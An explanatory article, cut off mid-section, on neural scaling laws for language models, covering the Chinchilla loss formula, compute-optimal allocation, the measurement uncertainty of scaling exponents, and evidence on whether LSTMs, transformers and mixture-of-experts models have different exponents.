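# Scaling laws with variable exponents: how architecture, scale and recursion change the relation between resources and AI performance

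## What does a fixed power law say about AI performance?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI system's performance to the resources used to build it. The best-studied ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, given its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Developers rely on these formulas because they can usually afford a very large training run only once. They first train small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the large model.

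The curve is nearly always a power law, meaning that performance varies with a resource raised to some power. That power, the exponent, is the same for small and large models, and most researchers have assumed it is also much the same across model designs. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) describe it as conventional wisdom that changing the architecture shifts the curve without changing the exponent, and they argue against this view. How much the dispute matters depends on what a fixed exponent implies and how much difference a change of 0.01 in the exponent makes.

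### Loss, compute and the floor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

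Three resources drive the loss down. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training tokens (D) measure the text it learns from. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard approximation that links them. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. Hence six operations per parameter per token:

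C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND approximation is accurate enough for nearly every purpose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) counted operations in full for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that the loss of any model exactly equals the entropy of the next token given the text before it, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. *Scaling Laws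 for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the fitted estimate of the entropy the irreducible loss and the remainder the reducible loss. The irreducible loss is written E.

The entropy of natural text is unknown, so the floor E has to be estimated in the same curve fit as the exponents, and the estimate of one affects the other. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a single power law in compute to the same training runs in two ways. The exponent is 0.044 when the floor is set to zero and 0.065 when the floor is fitted too (at about 0.99 nats).

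### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found a separate power law for each resource when the others were plentiful. Loss fell as N^(−0.076) for parameters (N), as D^(−0.095) for data (D), and as C^(−0.050) for compute (C) divided well between model size and data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so the loss falls by only about 5 percent.

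The power laws in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) set no lower limit on loss. The paper acknowledges that the trends must level off eventually, since language has non-zero entropy. It also finds that its equations contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. It gives that location an uncertainty of an order of magnitude in either direction.

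The work's practical advice was to use most of any new compute for bigger models, with parameter count N growing as C^0.73 and training tokens D only as C^0.27, where C is compute. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that these systems were far too large for the data they had seen. The formula they fitted has become the standard one:

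L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The first term, E, is the floor. The second is the shortfall of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. The third is the shortfall from stopping training after D tokens. The coefficients A and B scale the second and third terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

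For Gopher, the formula (with less heavily rounded exponents) gives a parameter term of 0.05 nats and a data term of 0.22. Adding the constant term brings the predicted loss to 1.97. Too much of Gopher's compute had gone into parameters, whose term was already small, and too little into data. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.09 and its data term 0.14, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.92.

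The gap between Chinchilla and Gopher is only 0.05 nats, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. The scaling law does not relate loss to exam scores, and one pair of models, which also differed in optimiser, does not establish that relation. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. A fixed power law therefore describes average prediction error, and inferring what a system can do also requires evidence of how that error relates to performance on tasks.

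### The best loss for a given budget

The formula has two inputs, parameters and tokens, but a developer usually starts from a compute budget. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out which split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for that budget, and how that lowest loss falls as the budget grows.

Fix C and replace D by C/(6N). A larger N now shrinks the parameter term and swells the data term, because every added parameter leaves fewer tokens affordable. The minimum lies where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

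α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

At the optimum, then, the two shortfalls stay in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With α = β both grow as the square root of compute, so that compute goes up as the square of model size. Substituting back, both terms fall at the same rate, and the loss becomes a power law in compute alone:

L = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

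Here K is a new coefficient that absorbs A, B and the factor of six. The expression for γ is easier to remember as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is always smaller than both α and β. Two exponents of about 0.3 combine into one of about 0.15, because the same budget has to cover both resources.

The allocation rule has an odd look, since the growth of the *parameters* has the *data* exponent on top. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same apparent contradiction in the figures of Kaplan and colleagues, where loss responds more strongly to data and yet the advice favours larger models. In the Chinchilla form the reason is plain. A term with a small exponent shrinks slowly, so its resource must grow faster for the two terms to stay in balance. (Kaplan and colleagues reached their 0.73 through a different equation, in training steps, so the formula above does not reproduce it.)

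The Chinchilla exponents give a γ of about 0.155. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) dispute the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, and their values for α and β give 0.178.

Cutting the reducible loss to a fraction f of its present value takes (1/f)^(1/γ) times as much compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) states the same relation in terms of a target loss L, with the compute needed to reach it growing as (L − E)^(−1/γ).

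| γ | Compute needed to cut reducible loss by 10% | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2× | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.10 | 2.9× | about 1,000× |
| 0.15 | 2.0× | about 100× |
| 0.20 | 1.7× | 32× |

Halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute when γ = 0.10, and about 100 times as much when γ = 0.15. Because the exponent is fixed, this factor is the same at every starting point. If the first halving multiplies compute by 100, so does the next, and the two together multiply it by 10,000. Lu calls this a ratio law. It relates relative changes in compute to changes in loss, but doesn't predict the level of capability at a given compute budget.

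The exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured is not directly comparable to Chinchilla's γ of 0.155, because theirs is the slope of the total loss and γ is the slope of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. When a law has a floor, the slope of the total loss equals γ times the reducible share of the loss. At Chinchilla's scale that share is about 12 percent, so the total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.02. The share shrinks as models improve, so a plot of total loss flattens even when γ is constant.

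The Chinchilla law's additive form implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on two large grids of training runs. They found that the law is accurate in the middle of the grid but errs by several percent where model size and data are most out of proportion. They raise the sum of its model-size and data terms to a further power k, where k = 1 is the original law. This reduced the average error on the most distant held-out runs of their own grid from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, though that set holds only three runs. On the other grid, the error at the same distance fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

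Including k leaves the condition for the compute-optimal split unchanged and changes the exponent in compute from γ to kγ. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* replaces the sum with the larger of the two terms, so scaling one resource far ahead of the other is pointless. That version also leads to αβ/(α+β). The fitted values of α and β differ between forms, so values fitted with one form should not be reused in another.

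### What a better exponent is worth

Suppose two architectures have the same floor E and the same loss at 10^20 FLOP, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimate is about the right budget for a model with one billion parameters. The first has an exponent γ of 0.15 and the second has 0.16. At 10^25 FLOP, about the right budget for 280 billion parameters, the second architecture's reducible loss is 11 percent lower.

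The usual way to express such a gap is the compute multiplier: how many times more compute the baseline needs in order to reach the same loss as the variant. Chen and colleagues obtain it by inverting the two fitted laws, that is, by reading off the compute at which each one reaches a given loss and dividing. For two laws with a common floor that tie at C₀, the multiplier at the loss the baseline reaches with compute C is

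(C/C₀)^(1 − γ_baseline/γ_variant)

With exponents of 0.15 and 0.16, the power is 0.0625. The multiplier is 1 at the tie, 1.15 after a tenfold increase in compute, 1.33 after a hundredfold increase and about 2 at 10^25 FLOP. In a training run that large, a difference of 0.01 in the exponent therefore saves about half the compute. Below the tie, the multiplier is less than 1. At 10^18 FLOP it is 0.75, so a developer who compared the two designs only on tiny models would have rejected the one that is better at large scale.

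A better coefficient, by contrast, gives the same multiplier at every scale. If the exponents are equal and only K differs, the multiplier is the ratio of the two coefficients raised to the power 1/γ, which doesn't depend on C. Such gains are limited but not small. At γ = 0.15, a coefficient 10 percent lower saves half the compute. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, a recent training algorithm, is 40 percent more compute-efficient than the older AdamW across scales. If that is treated as a constant multiplier of 1.4, the architecture with the better exponent in the example doesn't catch up until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A better exponent outweighs a decent coefficient over five orders of magnitude of compute, but not over one or two.

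*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a measured case of equal exponents. It compares a new architecture, NESTOR, with a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the multiplier lies between 1.13 and 1.29 with no trend over four scales. However, four scales is a small sample, and the spread in the multiplier is about as large as the drift in the example above over a single tenfold increase.

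Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report a multiplier that grows with compute. Their architecture adds depth during training, and its multiplier over a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They project 2.7 at 10^25. If the floors are equal, that growth requires exponents that differ by only about 5 percent. Their largest run matched the predicted curve at 8 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, but the projection extends to about 8,000 times the compute of that largest run.

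A multiplier can grow with scale without a better exponent. If the variant has a lower floor, the baseline can never reach some of the variant's losses, so the multiplier tends to infinity even when γ is the same for both. Changing how compute is split between parameters and tokens can have a similar effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the multiplier as a function of compute, called compute-equivalent gain, and calculates the gain from moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's. The gain shrinks at first and then grows with scale, though it stays below 10 across much of the range in current use. The paper classes this as scale-dependent progress without a simple change of exponent.

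### Three ways for an exponent to vary

When people say a scaling exponent "varies", they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that the exponent differs between architectures. Each architecture then follows an ordinary power law with its own fixed γ. On a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, these laws are straight lines with different slopes. Chen and colleagues make this claim, and the example with 0.15 and 0.16 shows how much such a difference would matter.

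A variable exponent may also mean that the exponent changes along a single architecture's curve, so that it can only be defined locally, as the slope at a given point. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits its runs with two slopes, about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, and suggests that published values near 0.05 may average over the two. Extrapolating from the steep part would greatly overestimate the gains from further scaling. But a wrong estimate of the loss floor E also bends the line, so that estimate needs to be checked before the two slopes are interpreted as separate regimes.

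The remaining possibility is that the law gains a new variable that counts repetitions and has its own exponent. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times with the same weights. If r passes through a block are as good as r^φ separate blocks, then φ is a loop exponent. Four passes would be as good as four distinct blocks at φ = 1 and as good as two at φ = 0.5, while at φ = 0 the extra passes would add nothing. One can write similar laws for the number of steps in a chain of reasoning, or for successive rounds in which AI systems improve AI systems. In all of these laws, α and β can keep the values that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. Loops still use compute, however, so a developer who adds more of them as the budget grows will see φ only through its effect on γ, and that effect is easy to mistake for a difference between architectures.

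## How precisely can a scaling exponent be measured?

Researchers rarely know a scaling exponent to within 0.01, although a difference of 0.01 was enough to halve the compute needed in the example at 10^25 FLOP. Several teams have fitted curves to the same Chinchilla experiments, and their results imply compute exponents γ from 0.155 to 0.199. Part of that spread comes from the curve fitting. The choice of runs, the method of counting parameters and the tuning of small models introduce further errors. Experimenters can measure the difference between two architectures' exponents more precisely than either exponent alone, but only if they treat both architectures alike.

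### From training runs to an exponent

Researchers estimate a scaling exponent from a grid of training runs, with models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets. Each model trains on the number of tokens that uses up its budget, D = C/(6N), so at a given budget smaller models see more text. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models this way, at six budgets from 4.64 × 10^17 to 2.15 × 10^19 FLOP.

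At a fixed compute budget, plotting loss against the logarithm of model size gives a shallow curve with a minimum. One fitting method, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, fits a parabola to the curve for each budget and takes the model size at its minimum as optimal. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of optimal model size against the logarithm of compute. The slope of this line is β/(α+β), the allocation exponent, which is the power of compute with which optimal model size grows. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users. The method is simple, but it recovers only the ratio of α to β. For example, an allocation exponent of 0.5 is compatible with α = β = 0.3, which gives γ = 0.15, and with α = β = 0.4, which gives γ = 0.20.

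The alternative is to fit the whole Chinchilla formula, with its five constants E, A, B, α and β, to all the runs at once. For each run, let z be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. The fit chooses the constants that give the lowest average penalty on z. Taking logarithms makes a 1 percent error count equally at high and low loss. The usual penalty is the Huber loss:

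½z² if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001

The fitting penalty grows with the square of small errors and roughly in proportion to larger ones. A run that is 1 percent off the curve gets about a fifth of the penalty that squaring would give, so a few outlying runs influence the fit less.

No formula gives the best constants, so a program starts from a guess and adjusts them until the penalty stops falling. Because different guesses can lead to different constants, Hoffmann and colleagues started from 4,500 combinations and kept the best result. Schwethelm and colleagues used 500 random starts. Even many starts can miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tried 3,125 starts on four published sets of runs and ended with penalties between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. They knew this because they had written an algorithm that finds upper and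 lower bounds on the minimum. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest penalty that any point in a box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit.

Error bars usually come from the bootstrap. The researcher resamples the runs with replacement, refits the law, repeats this a few hundred times and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of results. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) refitted its law to 200 resamples of 203 runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. These error bars reflect chance variation between runs but leave out any error that all the runs share, such as a wrong formula.

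### How the floor moves the exponent

Since γ is the slope of the reducible loss, an error in the floor E changes it. Suppose an architecture has a true floor of 1.7 nats and a true γ of 0.15, and reaches a loss of 2.30 at 10^21 FLOP. Its loss at 10^18 FLOP is then 3.39. Anyone who draws a line through these two points has to assume a floor first:

| Assumed floor (nats) | Resulting γ |
|---|---|
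| 0 | 0.056 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1.6 | 0.136 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.150 |
| 1.8 | 0.168 |
| 1.9 | 0.190 |

An error of 0.1 nats in the floor changes the exponent by 0.014 or 0.018, depending on the direction of the error. A wrong floor also bends the line, so runs at intermediate budgets should reveal the error, but the bend is small. With an assumed floor of 1.8, the point halfway along is only 0.015 nats off the line, while Czech and colleagues put the typical scatter of real runs around a fitted law at 0.01 to 0.05.

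The same thing happens when all five constants are free. Videau and colleagues describe E as hard to estimate because the other constants easily shift to offset it. The runs of Schwethelm and colleagues suggest how large the effect is. Their fit to all six budgets has E = 1.57, α = 0.199 and β = 0.369, while their fit without the two largest budgets has E = 1.85, α = 0.266 and β = 0.457. The implied γ rises from 0.129 to 0.168, yet both fits account for more than 99.5 percent of the variance in loss. The loop exponent φ, which compares architectures within the same set of runs, barely changed (0.459 and 0.453).

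### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses of the Chinchilla runs from the coordinates of the points plotted in the original paper. The published constants fitted those points poorly, and the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. They estimated that intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that the intervals were too narrow because an optimiser stopped too early during the bootstrap.

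Czech and colleagues later used several penalties to fit the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 FLOP. The last two columns of the table follow from α and β.

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | α | β | γ | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 0.51 |
| 217 runs, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.181 | 0.56 |
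| 217 runs, squared error in log loss | 1.89 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.196 | 0.56 |
| 217 runs, squared error in loss | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.199 | 0.57 |

Across the table, γ rises with the floor. The parameter exponent α is fairly stable, and nearly all the variation is in the data exponent β. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) splits the parameter term into separate terms for a model's width and depth, fits 235 of the recovered points and gets a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01. That range excludes every β in the table, but the error bar is valid only if the formula is right.

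Estimates of the allocation exponent agree more closely. The 2024 refit gives 0.51, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, so the corrected fit removed an inconsistency in the original paper. Mlodozeniec and Frei also cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) in which the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is fairly robust to the known discrepancies. These experiments are therefore more reliable for deciding how to split a compute budget than for forecasting the loss at a thousand times the compute.

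### Which runs pin the exponents down

The choice of runs can bias a fitted scaling law even without noise. Czech and colleagues showed this by applying the parabola method to losses calculated from a known law. When α equals β, the method recovers the law exactly. When they differ, the loss curve is asymmetric, and the parabola's minimum is off from the true minimum by the same factor at every budget, so the fitted exponent is right but the coefficient is wrong. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the error is small. The predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP is 0.3 percent too low if the sampled model sizes stay within a factor of 2 of the optimum, and 5.1 percent too low if they extend to a factor of 16.

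Off-centre sampling can do more harm. Experimenters have to guess the optimal number of tokens for each budget before they train anything. In one simulation, the guess was right at the smallest budget but three times too high at the largest, and this drift distorted the exponent too. Czech and colleagues see signs of such drift in the published curves of Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek, but they judge it by eye and don't estimate the error in each study. For Llama 3, they compared two fits to the same points. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method recommends about 60 percent more tokens than the five-constant fit. If the five-constant fit is right, following the parabola method would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed after they removed off-centre runs and budgets where the loss curve had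 hardly any curvature.

Even with perfectly centred runs and α = β, the parabola method gave about eight times the variance of the five-constant fit. An experimenter using it would need roughly eight times as many runs to get the same precision.

The five-constant fit can also be reduced to a search over two numbers, α and β. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds their best values exactly. A program can then check a fine grid of α and β values. Czech and colleagues recommend this method, known as variable projection. It nearly eliminates the risk of stopping at a poor fit, but different combinations of E and the exponents can still fit the data almost equally well.

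A different problem arises when every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) substitutes D = kN into the Chinchilla formula, where k is the fixed ratio, so both terms become powers of N, with exponents α and β. At 0.34 and 0.28, the two curves have almost the same shape, and many combinations of the coefficients A and B fit equally well. The numerical instability grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, which is 278 for a gap of 0.06, and it grows faster still when the exponents are also fitted. Such runs can be used to measure how loss falls with compute at that fixed ratio, but separating α from β requires varying the ratio.

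### Noise between runs

Training the same architecture twice, with a different random start or a different sample of data, gives slightly different losses. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured this variation in machine-translation models. They drew five training sets at each of three small data sizes, trained a model from scratch on each, and found that the loss varied by up to 2 percent. To estimate the effect on the exponent, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percent to the losses along a whole scaling curve and refitted the law, many times over. The data exponent, which is between 0.25 and 0.3 in most of their fits, varied with a standard deviation of 0.02.

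Most of that scatter comes from estimating other constants alongside the exponent. If the curve were a pure power law, 2 percent noise at the ten data sizes, which run from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs, would give the exponent a standard deviation of only about 0.003. But the formula has an extra constant for the model's limited capacity, which bends the curve when data is plentiful. A change in this constant can partly offset a change in the exponent, so estimating both makes the exponent's uncertainty about six times as large.

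Bansal and colleagues offer the 0.02 as a benchmark for comparing exponents from two experiments, and they found little difference in their own comparison of architectures. If each exponent has a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.028, so a gap of less than about 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The benchmark is for data exponents, and an error in one of these changes γ by a smaller amount. With Chinchilla's original values, an error of 0.02 in β alone changes γ by about 0.006, so a difference of 0.01 between two such values of γ would be only slightly more than one standard deviation. These estimates may overstate the noise in large runs, since Bansal and colleagues expect less noise with more data.

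Training choices can change a measured exponent more than chance does. One example is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit memorisation. When Bansal and colleagues picked the best dropout rate for each data size, instead of using one rate throughout, the exponent changed from 0.27 to 0.23. This change is twice the standard deviation from their noise simulation, although they call it relatively minor.

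### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best-known error of this kind concerns the allocation exponent. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated roughly C^0.5. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, the first rule makes the model about 4,500 times larger and the second about 300 times, a gap too large for noise to explain.

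Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the difference between the two exponents to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, from both the parameter count N and their estimate of compute. The table holds most of the parameters in a very small model but a negligible share in a large one.

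Under the Chinchilla formula, excluding the embedding table from the parameter count, as in Kaplan's N, can raise the allocation exponent. The table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the remaining parameters grow as the cube of the width if depth grows in proportion to width. Where the table holds most of the parameters, the total therefore grows only as the cube root of N. Replacing the total with N^(1/3) in the formula turns α into α/3, and the allocation exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β). With α = β, the same law gives an exponent of 0.75 for these small models and 0.5 for large ones. Kaplan's models started at 768 parameters, so many of them were small enough for the choice of count to matter.

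*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to three causes, which Mlodozeniec and Frei summarise as how FLOP are counted, how long warm-up lasts and tuning that depends on scale. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the adjustments to the parameters gradually grow. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should be trained on only 200 million tokens, so its training would end long before the warm-up did. As a result, the best models at small budgets were too small and trained for too long, and the line through the best sizes rose too steeply. Using the same optimiser settings at every scale distorted the line further. After Porian and colleagues corrected all three problems, their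 results closely matched those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the schedule that shrinks the adjustments towards the end of training, but Porian and colleagues found that schedule was not essential.

A handicap that worsens results by the same factor at every scale only shifts a line on logarithmic axes, but one that shrinks or grows with scale changes the line's slope. This can distort comparisons between architectures. If a team tunes its new design at every size but takes the baseline's settings from a paper about small models, the baseline will fall further behind as the models grow, and the new design will seem to have a better exponent.

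### Judging a fit by what it predicts

A close fit to the available runs is weak evidence that an exponent is correct. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai trained an image classifier on a growing number of examples and modelled its error rate using power laws with a floor. They fixed the exponent at several values between 0.24 and 0.40 and refitted the other constants each time. Over the range used for fitting, up to 500 million examples, the curves overlapped almost completely, and 0.24 fitted best. But 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples.

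They propose fitting a law on the lower half of the range and scoring it on the upper half. This is a better test than a random split, where most held-out runs are close to fitted ones. But the upper half extends the range by only a factor of 2, and developers extrapolate much further.

For each of their four sets of runs, which include Chinchilla and Llama 3, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the most extreme curves that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's result. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, these curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. These are worst cases, and part of the spread reflects the imperfect optimisation they had already documented. But better optimisation does not always help. In a synthetic example, two fits whose penalties were within 1 percent of the best possible still differed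 by a factor of 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the ten data points in that example from a curve with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, and added 2 percent noise. They then fitted a formula with a floor and one fixed exponent, and it matched the points well. A change in exponent and a floor can therefore be hard to tell apart over four orders of magnitude of compute.

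The Delphi suite, one of the four sets, allows a stricter test. It has 81 runs for fitting, at budgets up to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and seven held-out runs at budgets up to 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times larger.

### Checks for a claimed difference

Suppose a team reports γ = 0.15 for a standard transformer and 0.16 for a new design. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the difference is 7 percent of the reducible loss. If the reducible loss is 0.6 nats, that is about 0.04 nats, which is within the variation between individual runs. The difference can be detected with enough runs if the comparison passes some checks.

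- **Counting and tuning.** Both designs need the same rules for counting parameters and compute, embeddings included, and the team has to tune both at several sizes.
- **The floor.** Both designs predict the same text, and its entropy doesn't depend on the model. In the earlier example, assuming a floor of 1.8 for both designs turns 0.15 and 0.16 into 0.168 and 0.178, so the difference survives the mistake. If the fit instead gives the new design a floor of its own that is 0.1 nats too low, its exponent comes out at 0.146 and the better design looks worse. A design could really have a different floor, because of something it cannot learn at any size, but then the team has to show that the data can separate the floor from the exponent.
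- **A shared exponent as the rival explanation.** The team should also fit both designs with one exponent and separate coefficients. Extra constants nearly always improve a fit, so separate exponents have to do better on runs that the fit has not used.
- **An interval for the difference.** Each bootstrap round should resample and refit both designs together and record the gap between their exponents. Two separate intervals ignore the errors that the designs have in common. A few repeated runs with new random starts would show how much noise there is.
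- **Distance.** The team should publish its prediction before training the larger models, and those models have to be much larger. Chen and colleagues checked their curve at 8 times the compute of the fitted runs. Over a factor of 8, a difference of 0.01 in γ changes the reducible loss by 2 percent, or about 0.01 nats in this example, which a single run can hardly detect. At 300 times the compute the change is 6 percent.

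## Do LSTMs, transformers and mixture-of-experts models have different exponents?

The evidence that LSTMs, transformers and mixture-of-experts models have different scaling exponents is weak. In most comparisons, a better architecture lowers the loss by a similar factor at every scale, which improves the coefficient without changing the exponent. Some studies report different exponents, but using the same training recipe for every architecture, misestimating the irreducible loss, or the method of counting parameters can explain much of the difference.

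An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary from each token to the next. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token in the passage directly. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is usually a transformer in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts.

### The case for a common exponent

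The view that architecture changes only the coefficient is older than today's large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained six kinds of network for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using training sets that spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the task. Within a task, better architectures and optimisers lowered the curve without making it steeper.

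Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model size at each dataset size, and in most cases for the best batch size and learning rate too, but the exponent still depended heavily on the set-up. For translation, they trained an LSTM-based model at two fixed sizes and fitted a power law plus a constant for the error that remains once the model's capacity runs out. The exponent was 0.36 with 17 million parameters and 0.30 with 48 million. When they instead picked the best model size for each dataset size, it was about 0.13. Exponents from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing architectures, since even one architecture on one task gave values that differ almost threefold.

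Bansal and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2022. They translated English into German with three models of about 300 million parameters each. The first was an encoder–decoder transformer, which reads the source sentence with one stack of layers and writes the translation with another. The second kept the transformer encoder but used an LSTM to write the translation. The third was a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots. They fitted all three with

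L = a·(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a is the coefficient and c reflects the model's limited capacity. The exponent p was 0.285 for all three. The last column of the table follows from the fitted constants.

| Model | a | c | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder transformer | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.97 |
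| Decoder-only transformer | 1.817 | 0.110 | 0.97 |

When data is scarce, c hardly matters, and one architecture needs a fixed multiple of another's data to reach the same loss. That multiple is the ratio of their coefficients, raised to the power 1/p. The model with the LSTM decoder needs only about 8 percent more data than the full transformer.

With plentiful data, c matters more, so the models' loss curves can cross even though their exponent is the same. With these constants, the decoder-only model has the lowest loss on small datasets, but the encoder–decoder model has a lower loss than it does above about 9 million sentence pairs.

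Bansal and colleagues matched the training settings of the three models as closely as they could, but did not tune each one separately. In a repeat with Chinese and English, they chose the best dropout rate for the transformer and the LSTM hybrid at each dataset size, and one exponent again fitted both. They estimated the noise in a single exponent at about 0.02, so they could have missed a difference of 0.03, but not a large one. Unlike changing the architecture, changing the data had a clear effect. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19 when they replaced human translations with machine-made ones.

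Networks must also be large enough to share a common exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) trained small fully connected networks on up to 28,672 examples and found lower data exponents for networks with one or two layers than for deeper ones. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note from earlier work that the exponent seems not to depend on network size once the network is large enough. A network that runs out of capacity stops benefiting from more data, which flattens its curve and lowers the fitted exponent.

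### LSTMs and long passages

Much of the contrary evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns models that are small by current standards. Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction may depend on much earlier text. The transformers therefore had a lower overall loss, which is averaged over passages of 1,024 tokens.

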